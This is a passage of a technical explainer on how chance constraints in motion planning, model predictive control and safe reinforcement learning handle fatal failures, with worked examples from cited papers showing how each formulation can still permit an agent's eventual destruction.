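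The equivalence requires a model in which death is terminal, and many motion planners don't use one. In a path-planning example by Ono and colleagues, the equations of motion let a simulated vehicle enter an obstacle at one step and leave it at the next. The probability of being inside an obstacle at step t therefore leaves out vehicles that hit one earlier and moved on. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.0001 chance of putting the vehicle inside an obstacle. At any step, one vehicle in 10,000 is inside an obstacle, but by the end 9.5% have hit one. A designer who read the 0.0001 limit at each step as a limit on the probability of having crashed by the end would underestimate that risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

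### Boole's inequality

A planner can also work in the other direction and choose limits for the single steps that are strict enough to guarantee the limit on the mission. Boole's inequality makes this possible. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \cdots \text{ or } A_N) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \cdots + P(A_N).$$

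If the step limits add up to δ, the mission as a whole has at most a δ probability of failing, whether or not failures at different steps are independent.

For δ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, equal shares give every step a limit of δ/N = 0.0001. An agent with exactly this hazard at every step dies during the mission with probability 0.0952, so it leaves about 0.005 of its tolerance unused. The equal hazard that uses all of it satisfies (1−h)^1000 = 0.9, which gives

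$$h = 1 - 0.9^{1/1000} \approx 0.00010536,$$

about 5.4% more than δ/N. The difference arises because the sum counts the hazard at step 900 in full, although almost 9% of the copies are dead by then and can't die again.

Ono and colleagues note that the loss from using Boole's inequality is of the order of δ² if failures at different steps are independent, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With many equal hazards the loss is roughly δ²/2, or 0.5 percentage points for a tolerance of 10% and 0.005 percentage points for a tolerance of 1%. They measured the loss on a 50-step path through obstacles. With a tolerance of 10%, the plan's step probabilities added up to 8.70%, and the vehicle failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. With a tolerance of 1%, the figures were 0.95% and 0.81%. In the first case, Boole's inequality accounts for the smaller part of the gap between 10% and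 8.05%, the part from 8.70% to 8.05%. The rest comes from the search for λ, which can't always hit the tolerance exactly.

The loss can be much larger if the sum counts one failure several times. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three steps. Under the first policy, the system becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. Under the second, it becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The sum is 0.3 for the first policy, because it counts the same failure at all three steps, and 0.2 for the second. If the policies are otherwise equally good, the planner picks the second, which fails twice as often, and raising the penalty for failure never changes its choice.

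In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay out of a forbidden area with probability 0.6, and the positions with the lowest cost lay inside that area. The method based on Boole's inequality found a policy with a cost of 5,822, while the exact method found one with a cost of 4,122. In another simulation, a fishery had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 0.75. Using Boole's inequality made this problem infeasible, although some policies satisfied the constraint.

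Neither result is a strong objection to the inequality when failure is real death. If the model counts only entry into the terminal state, as a survival constraint should, then "dies at step 1", "dies at step 2" and so on are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up exactly to P(T ≤ N). The only remaining loss is the small one from writing the step limits as hazards.

### Moving risk to where it is useful

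Equal shares have another drawback, which the 5.4% doesn't measure. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 steps cross open ground without any risk, while ten lead through a narrow gap between rocks. Equal shares allow a hazard of 0.0001 at each of those ten steps, so the agent can take a total risk of only about 0.001, although its tolerance is 0.1. If the gap is more dangerous than that, the agent has to take a detour, even when the mission limit would allow it to go through. The planner can instead move the unused shares from the open ground to the gap, giving each of the ten steps there a limit of 0.01.

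Engineers call this risk allocation. In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams solve the problem at two levels. The upper level splits the tolerance among the steps, and the lower level finds the best controls for that split. Finding the best split exactly is hard, so they use a faster iterative method that gives up a little performance. They tested it on planning the depth of an autonomous underwater vehicle.

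The landing algorithm allocates risk without explicitly assigning each step a share, and a Tech Briefs note on the work identifies risk allocation as a key idea behind it. Failure carries the same penalty λ at every step, so the plan takes exactly those risks whose benefit exceeds the expected penalty. On the grid with obstacles, the vehicle went through a narrow gap at a risk tolerance of 10% and through a wider gap at 1% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, it took a longer way round. Each plan took most of its risk near the obstacles, where doing so shortened the route.

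### A variable that remembers whether the path was safe

Newer methods do without Boole's inequality. Let s_k be 1 if the state at step k is safe and 0 if it isn't. The whole path is safe only if the product s_0 s_1 ⋯ s_N equals 1, and a planner can't work out this product from the present state, because it depends on everywhere the vehicle has been. Schmid and colleagues solve this in their 2023 paper with a memory variable like the one that Cordiano and colleagues use for unlimited time:

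$$b_0 = s_0, \qquad b_{k+1} = b_k\, s_{k+1}.$$

Once b drops to 0 it stays there, so the probability of a safe mission is the expected value of b at the last step. The planner can add a reward of λ at the end if b is still 1, and ordinary dynamic programming works again. A model with a terminal state doesn't need the extra variable, because being alive at step N implies that nothing fatal has happened.

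Wang and Gros had developed an exact method a year earlier by adding a whole function to the state, which makes the computation much heavier. They also explain that ordinary dynamic programming can handle a penalty on the mission's failure probability if the penalty is linear, meaning that each additional percentage point of risk adds the same amount. A penalty with a fixed weight λ is linear, but a hard limit is not, because it imposes no penalty up to δ and forbids any risk above it. The search over values of λ connects the hard limit to penalties that dynamic programming can handle.

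Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, extend the variable to missions that must reach a target. The variable is 1 while the vehicle is safely under way, 2 once it has reached the target, and 0 if it has entered an unsafe state first. For a finite number of states and actions, they find an exactly optimal policy by linear programming, whereas the 2023 method only approaches one.

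The extra variable lets the best action depend on history. Two vehicles in the same place at the same step may need different actions if only one has a past violation. In the 2023 simulations, a vehicle that had once entered the forbidden area kept going through it by the lowest-cost route, since it could no longer earn the reward for a safe mission. An agent that dies has no such second phase. While it is alive, it doesn't have to track its remaining risk budget, unlike the agent in the last section, provided that it follows a plan made once for the whole mission. It only needs to know its state and the current step, because the planner has already fixed the action for each combination of the two, using a single value of λ.

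### Why the best plan may start with a coin toss

In the landing table, the plan chosen under a tolerance of 0.1% had a failure probability of only 0.016%, which left most of the tolerance unused. This happened because no penalty on failure produces a plan with a risk of 0.1%. When the penalty is below about 800, the optimal plan aims near target D and its risk is too high. Above that, the optimal plan aims near target E and is far safer than the rule requires.

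Schmid and colleagues prove in 2023 that the best policy under a mission limit needs at most two deterministic plans, between which the agent chooses at random before it starts. If the riskier plan fails with probability r₁ and the safer one with probability r₂, it should follow the riskier one with probability

$$p = \frac{\delta - r_2}{r_1 - r_2}.$$

For the plans in the first two rows of the landing table, p is about 0.086. Choosing randomly between them with this probability would bring the failure probability to exactly 0.1% and shorten the expected drive by about 60 centimetres.

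Hardly any mission manager would accept that trade. In about one mission out of twelve, the lander would follow a plan with a failure probability of almost 1%, ten times the tolerance. The risk limit holds only on average, before the result of the draw is known. Ayton and Williams exclude such draws, which makes planning harder. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* notes that finding the best deterministic policy under a risk limit is NP-hard even for two steps, so no known method is fast on every large instance. The paper therefore offers a fast approximation for problems in which few states share the same possible futures.

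### After the last step

All these methods enforce the limit only up to step N. A drone can reach step N far from its charger with an almost empty battery. The mission counts as safe because the drone is still flying, but it crashes at step N + 1. In the fishery, the same effect appeared before the deadline. The policy based on Boole's inequality protected the stock for most of the 100 steps, then fished it to collapse near the end, when only a few steps of penalty remained.

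A designer can prevent some of this by specifying where the agent must be at the end. If a mission only succeeds when the drone reaches its charger, the drone with the empty battery has failed. The three-valued variable covers this kind of requirement. But the requirement only postpones the problem, because the agent still has a future after it arrives. The Mars constraint ends at touchdown, and the plan treats the drive of about 640 metres that follows as a distance to shorten and assigns it no risk.

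Now suppose the same vehicle flies one mission after another, each with a new tolerance of 10%. If it uses the tolerance in full, its chance of surviving n missions is 0.9^n, which is 0.35 after ten missions and less than 0.01 after 44. On average the vehicle is lost on its tenth mission. Although every mission meets its limit, a vehicle that never retires is certain to be destroyed eventually. To keep the total risk of ten missions at 10%, the designer would have to limit the risk of each to about 1.05%.

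Whether this matters depends on what the designer wants to protect. If an operator sends a new vehicle each time and expects to lose one in ten, a renewed limit gives that result. Schmid and colleagues (2023) describe their formulation as suited to systems that return to their initial state after N steps and repeat the task endlessly. An agent that has died can't return to its initial state, so for a single agent the designer has to stop renewing the limit or shrink the tolerances.

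### Controllers that keep re-planning

Many controllers renew the limit much more often than once per mission. In model predictive control, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again. This planning window moves forward with the agent, so a constraint on the window doesn't cover the end of the mission until the window reaches it.

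With a window of 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent that can work or shelter works until it dies, because constant work has a death probability of 0.095 within any window and so is always acceptable. A longer window doesn't help if each plan puts work before shelter. Like the forgetful agent in the last section, this agent starts every plan with a full tolerance, so it never reaches the sheltering part.

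The agent could take much greater risks if it had the opportunity. Suppose it can take an action with a hazard of 0.1 and then shelter safely. A plan to take this action now and shelter for the rest of the window exactly meets the limit of 0.1 on total risk. The controller can make the same plan again at the next step, so the chance of survival can fall to 0.35 after ten steps rather than ten missions. Limiting the total risk in each window therefore limits only the hazard at each step of the agent's actual behaviour.

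The field's terminology can obscure this. Wang and Gros avoid the common term "joint chance constraint" because authors have used it for several requirements at a single step, for a whole mission, and for the controller's window alone. In 2022 they knew of no controller of this kind that rigorously guaranteed a limit on the whole mission, and they described their own earlier attempt as tentative. One remedy is to pass the remaining risk budget from each plan to the next by the rule in the last section, so the controller never gets a fresh tolerance. Another, for a mission that ends at step N, is to fix the end of the window there and let the window shrink as the mission proceeds.

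### When failure is the cheaper option

In the cases so far, the agent died because it accepted risk for the sake of something else, but it can also fail on purpose. Schmid and colleagues remarked in 2023 that policies under a mission limit may be "controversial" for this reason. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to one step and two actions. One action has a cost of 0 and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The constraint requires a success probability of at least 0.25, or equivalently a failure tolerance of 0.75.

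An agent that always makes the attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and has a cost of 1. An agent that makes it half the time succeeds with probability 0.25 and has an expected cost of 0.5. The second policy is the only optimal one. It chooses the action that is certain to fail in half of all runs, because the planner averages the cost over all runs and these failed runs lower the average.

The price λ determines when this happens in longer missions. If the safest feasible continuation has cost C and succeeds with probability V, and giving up adds no further cost, giving up is better whenever C > λV. Deliberate failure therefore becomes attractive when the rest of the journey is long or unlikely to succeed. In the example, λ is 2 and the two sides are equal, so the agent is indifferent and can randomise between the actions.

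An agent's incentive to survive depends on how the designer writes the objective. An agent that minimises fuel or time, like Shi and colleagues' drone, stops adding to its total when it dies, so it can do better by dying early. The agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step of work has the opposite incentive, since death ends its rewards.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues argue that trading safety for lower cost makes sense when the violation is reversible, such as an office getting too warm in summer, but not for an airline, because the fuel saved when an aircraft crashes is not a gain. They therefore give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the required success probability. A failed run gets weight 0, so failing early no longer lowers the average cost. In the example, always making the attempt is then as good as making it half the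 time. To break such ties, they add a second optimisation intended to select the safest of the tied policies.

If every successful run had weight 1, the agent could lower its average cost by failing on high-cost runs that would otherwise succeed. The planner may therefore also give weight 0 to successful runs whose cost is too high, as long as the remaining successes meet the required probability. Runs with weight 0 affect neither the average cost nor the constraint, so the agent gains nothing by making them fail. To apply this rule, the agent has to keep track of its accumulated cost, so the best action again depends on history.

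The paper tests both formulations on a simulated delivery robot that must reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of 0.6, while moving as little as possible. Under the standard objective, the robot often stayed near its starting point instead of attempting the delivery, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the repaired objective, it set out and steered close to obstacles, and most of its failures were accidents. The repaired objective reduced the average movement cost of a successful delivery in all four test environments, by between 1% and 24%. In the environment with the largest reduction, this cost fell from 9.21 to 7.04, while the average cost of a failed run rose from 0.73 to 4.10.

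These experiments also count arriving late as "unsafe", so a robot that gave up was usually intact. The tests show that a planner will abandon a task to save effort, and the same calculation would favour a crash if crashing were the lowest-effort way to end the run. The repair also has a drawback where failed runs cost real money, because it ignores whatever the agent spends before it fails. In the simplest environment, the average cost over all runs rose from 9.84 to 12.53.

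The constraint permits the same failures under either objective, and the robot may still fail in four runs out of ten. But the incentive affects how to interpret the survival figures for repeated missions. If an agent takes no more risk than its task demands, its chance of surviving ten missions is at least 0.35. If failure lowers the cost that the planner minimizes, the planner has a reason to use the whole risk tolerance on every mission, and the chance of survival is likely to be about 0.35.

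## A controller with a discounted violation budget

The re-planning controllers at the end of the last section limit risk only within a moving time window. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) describes a controller that limits risk over unlimited time. It has a budget for future violations, in which later violations count for less, and it carries an updated budget from each plan to the next. A violation is a step at which the system is outside its allowed range, for example when a tank holds too much liquid. The system keeps running afterwards and can return to the range.

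### When no plan satisfies the constraints

Like the controllers in the last section, this one uses model predictive control, so it makes a new plan at every step. Each new plan has to satisfy the constraints from the system's current state. If no plan does, the optimisation has no solution and the controller has no action to take. Engineers therefore look for recursive feasibility, a guarantee that the optimisation problem will have a solution at every time step (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024, *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*). The usual proof shows that if a feasible plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step.

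This is fairly easy to arrange without random disturbances. The controller can drop the action it just took, keep the rest of the old plan and add one more action at the end. The new plan is feasible if the old one ended in a region where some known action keeps the system within that region. If disturbances have a known maximum size, the designer can choose a region they cannot push the system out of.

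Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, point out that such unbounded disturbances almost surely carry the state out of any bounded set eventually. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) calls recursive feasibility "generally unattainable" for such noise, so it assumes bounded disturbances. Most of the work that Knaup and Tsiotras survey makes the same assumption, sometimes by cutting off the tails of a Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues object that such controllers become more cautious as the assumed bounds become more pessimistic.

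### Why the limit is discounted

Their model is linear:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + \omega_k.$$

Here x is the state, u the control input and ω a random disturbance with mean zero. The controller knows the covariance of the disturbance, a measure of its typical size in each direction, but needs neither its distribution nor a bound on it. The constraint is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(\|Cx_k\| \ge t) \le e.$$

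The matrix C selects the constrained quantities, t is the limit on their size, and e is the budget. The budget can be above 1 because it limits a discounted sum rather than a probability. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so a system that was always in violation would have a total of 10.

Without the discount, no finite budget would be enough, because noise arrives at every step and no controller can cancel a disturbance before it happens. In the paper's numerical example, even a controller that always aimed the constrained quantity at the middle of its range would violate the limit with probability 0.0049 at each step, and no other controller can do better. Over unlimited time, these probabilities add up to infinity and a violation is certain to happen eventually, so no controller in this example can meet the undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint for any tolerance below 1. With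 γ = 0.9, their discounted sum is only about 0.05.

In *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, a longer account of the method, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2020) use discounting because it keeps the constraint well defined and gives the near future priority over long-run behaviour. They describe this priority as vital for recursive feasibility when disturbances may be unbounded.

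The controller also minimises an undiscounted cost, the squared distance of the state and the input from their targets. Because only the violation budget is discounted, a late violation uses almost none of it, while any reduction in cost it brings counts in full. By contrast, Brázdil and colleagues discount the objective but not the constraint, as do Cordiano and colleagues.

### How the controller calculates its budget

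Exact violation probabilities are hard to compute, so the controller uses an upper bound from Chebyshev's inequality:

$$P(\|Cx\| \ge t) \le \frac{E\|Cx\|^2}{t^2}.$$

The ratio ‖Cx‖²/t² is never negative and is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs, so its average is at least the probability of a violation. The average splits into a part from the predicted mean, which the controller can influence, and a part from the accumulated noise, which it can calculate in advance. Calculating them requires only the mean and covariance of the disturbance.

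The plan covers N steps, but the constraint applies to all future steps. The calculation assumes that after step N the controller follows a fixed feedback rule, with the input proportional to the distance from the target. The infinite sum over these later steps, called the tail term, then has an exact formula. Its noise part contains the factor 1/(1−γ), which is finite only because γ is below 1.

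At the next step the controller does the following:

1. It measures the new state and works out the disturbance that has just occurred.
2. It shifts the old plan forward by one step and corrects each planned input for that disturbance, using the feedback rule.
3. It calculates the discounted sum of Chebyshev bounds for this corrected plan, including the tail, and makes the result its new budget.
4. It searches for the cheapest plan within the new budget and carries out the first action.

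The search in step 4 always has a solution, because the corrected old plan fits the budget exactly. If a large disturbance makes that plan worse, the budget rises to match, so the method achieves recursive feasibility without bounds on the noise.

A limit that rises whenever things go badly may seem to be no limit at all. The protection comes from a result about averages. Write ε_k for the budget at step k. Yan and colleagues prove in 2018 that

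$$\gamma\,E_k[\varepsilon_{k+1}] \le \varepsilon_k - \frac{\|Cx_k\|^2}{t^2},$$

where E_k is the expected value given what the controller knows at step k. The last term is the charge for the present step. Multiplying the inequality for step k by γ^k and adding up over all steps cancels the intermediate budgets. What remains shows that the expected discounted charges never exceed the starting budget. By Chebyshev's inequality, the discounted sum of violation probabilities is smaller still, so the original constraint holds if the first budget is e.

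With a budget of 3.5 and γ = 0.9, the ceiling on the expected next budget is 3.5/0.9 ≈ 3.89 when the constrained quantity is zero, since the charge is then zero. At half the limit, the charge is 0.25 and the ceiling is 3.61. At the limit, the charge is 1 and the ceiling is 2.78. Approaching the limit therefore lowers the ceiling even if the controller never exceeds the limit. The ceiling equals the current budget when the charge is 0.35, which happens at about 59% of the limit.

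Dividing by γ raises the budget, as it does in the budget rule for the agent that works or shelters, but there is no division by a survival probability because the system survives every violation. Unlike the earlier rule, this rule also discards any unused budget. If the chosen plan needs less than its budget, the next budget starts from what the plan needs, and the inequality is strict.

Yan and colleagues expect the budget to grow quickly at first when the discount factor γ is close to 0, and to fall at first when γ is close to 1.

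### Why the constraint fades

Yan and colleagues show that the controller's behaviour converges to the feedback rule used in the tail if that rule is the one that would minimise the cost without the constraint. At each step, the corrected old plan is available as a fallback, so the new plan can't have a higher predicted cost. The controller's long-run average cost is therefore no higher than that of using the feedback rule all the time. That rule already has the lowest possible average cost, so the two averages must be equal, and obeying the constraint doesn't raise the cost in the long run.

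Strictly, the comparison of averages shows only that departures from the unconstrained rule become negligible on average, so rare departures are still possible. Even so, how often the system violates its limit in the distant future depends on the cost function and the noise, not on the size of the budget. This holds for any budget, however small, that allows a feasible plan at the start.

In the paper's example, the unconstrained rule keeps the constrained quantity around 0.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.42. The limit is 1, so a controller that had converged to this rule would violate it in about 18% of steps, forever. It would still satisfy the discounted constraint, because a constant violation probability of 0.18 adds up to a discounted total of 1.8, about half of the budget of 3.5.

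### Two simulated systems

The example in the 2018 paper has a two-dimensional state, Gaussian noise, γ = 0.9 and a planning window of seven steps. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps, the discounted sum of violations averaged 0.83, against a budget of 3.5. Longer runs would hardly have changed this average, because a violation at step 100 has a weight of about 0.00003. In a separate test of 100 runs, the average cost per step was 0.504, below the guaranteed ceiling of 0.530.

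Yan and colleagues attribute the unused budget to Chebyshev's inequality. The unconstrained rule would probably satisfy the constraint, since its discounted sum is about 1.4 when calculated from the Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues say it might not, because its Chebyshev bounds add up to 4.70, which is more than the budget. In the long run, the Chebyshev bound on the rule's violation probability is 0.56, three times the true value. Much of the controller's caution in this example therefore came from not using the shape of the noise.

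The 2020 paper reduces this loss by letting the controller choose its feedback rule as it goes along, from a list prepared in advance. The rules range from very cautious to the unconstrained one. The test system is a pair of connected tanks with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1.5:

| Controller | Average cost per step | Discounted sum of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cautious rule | 639.9 | 0.448 |
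| First selection method | 8.4 | 0.914 |
| Second selection method | 96.2 | 0.769 |

All three stay within the budget, but the cautious rule's cost is about 76 times that of the first selection method. Both methods move along the list only towards the unconstrained rule. All 10,000 runs of the first method had reached it by step 200. The second moves more slowly and did better over the first 40 steps.

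In another test on the same tanks, Yan and colleagues compared their controller with one that plans against randomly sampled disturbances. With the first selection method, their controller had a lower average cost than the sampling controller (54.8 against 62.9) and fewer discounted violations (0.71 against 1.30). With the second, it had the fewest discounted violations of the three, 0.67, but the highest average cost, 75.3.

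### If a violation were fatal

Neither paper covers fatal violations, and their model excludes them. In the model, the system is controllable, meaning that without noise, suitable inputs could bring it from any state to any other. A fatal violation would put the system in a terminal state, which no input can bring it out of. The calculations below therefore apply the papers' constraint to a case it was not designed for.

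Let γ be 0.9 and the budget 0.5, and use exact probabilities instead of Chebyshev's bound. If violations are recoverable, a violation probability of 0.05 at every step is allowed forever:

$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots) = \frac{0.05}{1-0.9} = 0.5.$$

The system is out of range once in 20 steps on average and recovers each time.

Now suppose the agent can't leave the violating state. After its death at step T, every later step is a violation too. If a violation at step 1 has full weight, the death uses

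$$\gamma^{T-1}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{\gamma^{T-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the budget. The constraint then requires E[γ^(T−1)] ≤ 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is the discounted constraint from the first section with a tolerance of 0.05. The constant hazard that meets it exactly is

$$h^* = \frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{1-0.05\times 0.9} \approx 0.0052.$$

An agent with this hazard lives for about 191 steps on average and is certain to die eventually. A policy that is certain to kill the agent at step 30 would also satisfy the constraint.

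The budgets in the two papers are larger, and so are the hazards they would permit:

| Budget (γ = 0.9) | Permitted violation probability per step, if recoverable | Permitted hazard per step, if fatal | Mean life at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0052 | 191 steps |
| 1.5 (tanks) | 0.15 | 0.017 | 58 steps |
| 3.5 (first example) | 0.35 | 0.051 | 20 steps |

Counting the steps after death makes the constraint about ten times stricter in the first row, but it doesn't change the outcome. If only the moment of death counted, a budget of 0.5 would allow a hazard of 0.091 and a mean life of 11 steps.

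The budget update would also lose its purpose. After a recoverable violation, the larger budget permits further violations while the controller brings the system back. Once the agent is dead, every plan violates the constraint at every later step, with a discounted total of 10. The update would set the budget to 10, so the optimisation would remain feasible. Recursive feasibility guarantees only that the controller can always find a plan that meets its current budget, not that the system is safe.

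Fiacchini and colleagues use the example of a flat tyre to argue that a controller should be able to recover from a violation. Once the tyre is flat, the driver has to fix it, and an earlier guarantee that a puncture was unlikely doesn't help. Their own controller plans from the measured state. If no plan from there meets the constraints, it enlarges the permitted region as little as possible, and they prove that the expected need for this vanishes over time. They class the discounted controller among backup schemes that help steer the state back. The tyre argument assumes that the damage can be repaired, so it gives no reason to relax a limit whose violation would destroy the car.

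### The case for discounting

The discounted budget is a reasonable rule for recoverable violations. An operator of two tanks may well care most about the next few minutes and accept that the level will occasionally leave its range for as long as the plant runs. In return, the controller needs no bound on the disturbances, can always compute a plan, and meets the constraint it started with. Even the larger test problem took under a millisecond to solve at each step.

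Discounting is one of several ways to get feasibility under unbounded noise. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) mentions it but instead applies the constraints to a nominal state, which evolves as if there were no noise, while measurements of the real state still influence the plan. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends this idea to disturbances whose distribution is uncertain. If the controller's first optimization problem is feasible, every later one is too, whatever the disturbances, and a limit on the violation probability holds at each step and does not weaken over time. Fiacchini and colleagues object that methods of this kind give their guarantee from the initial state rather than the current one. The limit also applies to each step separately, so a system that can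 recover may still violate the constraints repeatedly.

If violations are fatal and the noise never weakens, switching to an undiscounted limit doesn't prevent the agent's eventual death. In the 2018 example, the violation probability is at least 0.0049 per step, so the agent would die within about 206 steps on average, even under the most careful control. A limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe range is achievable only under other conditions, such as bounded noise or, as Cordiano and colleagues show, noise that fades quickly enough. Without such conditions, the designer can only influence how long the agent is likely to last. A γ of 0.9 is poorly suited to that because it gives an average horizon of ten steps, whereas a finite-horizon constraint lets the designer set the period directly.

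## Learning agents trained under survival limits

The controllers in the last section use known equations for the system they control. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such equations, so it has to estimate a policy's reward and danger from experience. Researchers have included the danger in the training problem in several ways, mostly with a discount factor. In their experiments, the agent typically survives the bad event, such as a robot driving through a hazard or a power line carrying too much current, and the run continues. The same formulas permit very different risks if the bad event is the agent's own death.

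### One charge for dying, or one for every step spent dead

A common safety limit in reinforcement learning caps an expected discounted cost:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Here c_t is the cost at step t and d is the cost limit. To turn this into a survival constraint, the designer has to decide which steps have a cost. If entering the terminal state has a cost of 1, a death at step T adds γ^(T−1) to the discounted total cost, and the limit is the discounted constraint with tolerance d. If every step the agent spends dead has a cost of 1, the same death adds γ^(T−1)/(1−γ), as in the last section, and the tolerance on the discounted death probability is only d(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the first tolerance is 100 times the second.

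Suppose the limit d is 1. If an agent receives a penalty only when it dies, its total penalty can never exceed 1, so the limit allows any behavior, even dying at the first step. An agent that receives a penalty for every step it spends dead has to keep its discounted death probability at or below 0.01.

A training program can change one rule into the other by accident. If it ends the episode when the agent dies and starts a new one, it counts the fatal step against the agent but not the steps after it. If the designer chose d expecting every step after death to count, the limit is then 100 times looser than planned.

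*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) explains a practical advantage of penalizing an agent for each unsafe step in tasks of fixed length. The agent must stay safe for the whole task with probability at least 1−δ. That probability depends on every step, so sample-based estimates of how it changes with the policy are very noisy. The average number of unsafe steps can be estimated with less noise, and an agent that averages at most δ unsafe steps per task also meets the probability limit.

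However, the count is far too strict for death. Over 1,000 steps with δ = 0.1, an agent with a constant hazard could have a death probability of only about 0.0002, because a death at the first step counts 1,000 times. Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that gives the agent credit for each run of consecutive safe steps. Requiring longer runs brings the count closer to the true probability but makes the estimates noisier. In this example, runs of 901 steps would allow a death probability of about 0.001, and a single run of 1,000 steps would allow the full 0.1. They tested the method on six simulated tasks with a ball and a car and reported a better balance of reward and safety than at either extreme.

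### A coin toss between two actions

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) require that, from every safe state, the agent stay safe for the next N steps with probability at least 1−δ. They choose a finite period because no agent can guarantee a given level of safety indefinitely under unbounded disturbances. The N-step period restarts at every step, as it does in a re-planning controller. If leaving the safe region were fatal, N = 30 and δ = 0.1 would allow a constant 0.35% chance of death per step, and the agent would live for about 285 steps on average.

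Their main result is that, under this limit, an agent following the best policy needs at most two actions in each state and chooses between them by tossing a possibly biased coin. Suppose one action has no risk and a value of 0, another has a risk of 0.1 and a value of 3, and a third has a risk of 0.2 and a value of 10. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best single action is worth 3. Tossing a fair coin between the first and third actions also has an average risk of 0.1, but is worth 5 on average.

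The best mixture at a given risk needs only two actions, because a mixture's risk and value are averages of its actions' risks and values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. On a graph of value against risk, this mixture lies on a straight line between the points for two actions. With a risk tolerance of zero, the agent can use only actions that carry no risk, so a policy without randomness does just as well.

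Training under the moving limit is difficult, so Shen and colleagues replace it with a cap of δ on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. They prove that meeting this cap guarantees meeting the limit if the discount factor is large enough and the period short enough, but they give no formula for choosing either. For death, the formula is simple. Their discounting starts one step earlier, so a death within N steps adds at least γ^N/(1−γ) to the count. If γ^N ≥ 1−γ, the cap keeps the probability of death within N steps at or below δ. With their safety discount of 0.995, this condition holds for periods of up to 1,057 steps. Certain death at step 2,000 adds only 0.009 to the count, so a cap of 0.1 permits it.

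In one simulation, a point moves towards a goal past two dangerous circles. At a violation probability of 17%, a policy that was not randomized took a detour and had a mean reward of 0.87, while a randomized policy that sometimes risked the gap between the circles earned 1.83. Above about 22%, the first policy could also use the gap, and the advantage disappeared. On the Safety Gym benchmark, where a simulated robot looks for goals among hazards, mixing policies at random improved on four existing algorithms. The gain appeared at cost limits where reward rose at an increasing rate as the limit loosened.

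The practical version would need care if failure were fatal. Its theory averages the results of two policies, as if the agent picked one at random at the start and kept it, but the algorithm picks again at every step. For example, if the agent that can work or shelter picks once, with probability 0.1 of working constantly, it eventually dies with probability 0.1. If it picks at every step with the same odds, it is certain to die eventually.

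### A limit on the cost of each run

An expected cost can be low even if a few runs are disastrous. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore limit how often a run may be too costly:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}c_t \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The sum runs over unlimited time, so the rule looks like a permanent one. But suppose the only cost is a charge of 1 on dying. The total for a run that ends in death is then γ^(T−1), which is acceptable if it is at most d. Taking logarithms gives

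$$\gamma^{T-1}\le d \iff T-1 \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln\gamma}.$$

For d between 0 and 1, let N be the right-hand side rounded up to a whole number. A death breaks the cost limit if and only if it happens in the first N steps, so the whole constraint reduces to P(T ≤ N) ≤ δ.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, N is 230. The agent must survive 230 steps with probability at least 1−δ. A death at step 230 costs 0.1001 and breaks the limit, while a death at step 231 costs 0.0991. An agent that destroys itself at step 231 in every run therefore satisfies the constraint for any δ, even δ = 0. (If the agent pays in its first dead state rather than for the fatal action, the protected period is one step shorter.)

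The table compares this rule with the cap on expected cost, for γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 0.1 and, in the second row, δ = 0.1:

| Rule | Pay once, on dying | Pay for every step spent dead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost at most 0.1 | Average life of about 900 steps at the highest steady hazard | About 100,000 steps |
| Discounted cost at most 0.1 in 90% of runs | Survive 230 steps in 90% of runs | Survive 688 steps in 90% of runs |

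Raising the charge a hundredfold makes the agent in the first row live about a hundred times as long, but in the second row it adds only 458 steps to the protected period. Both rules still allow behavior that makes death certain.

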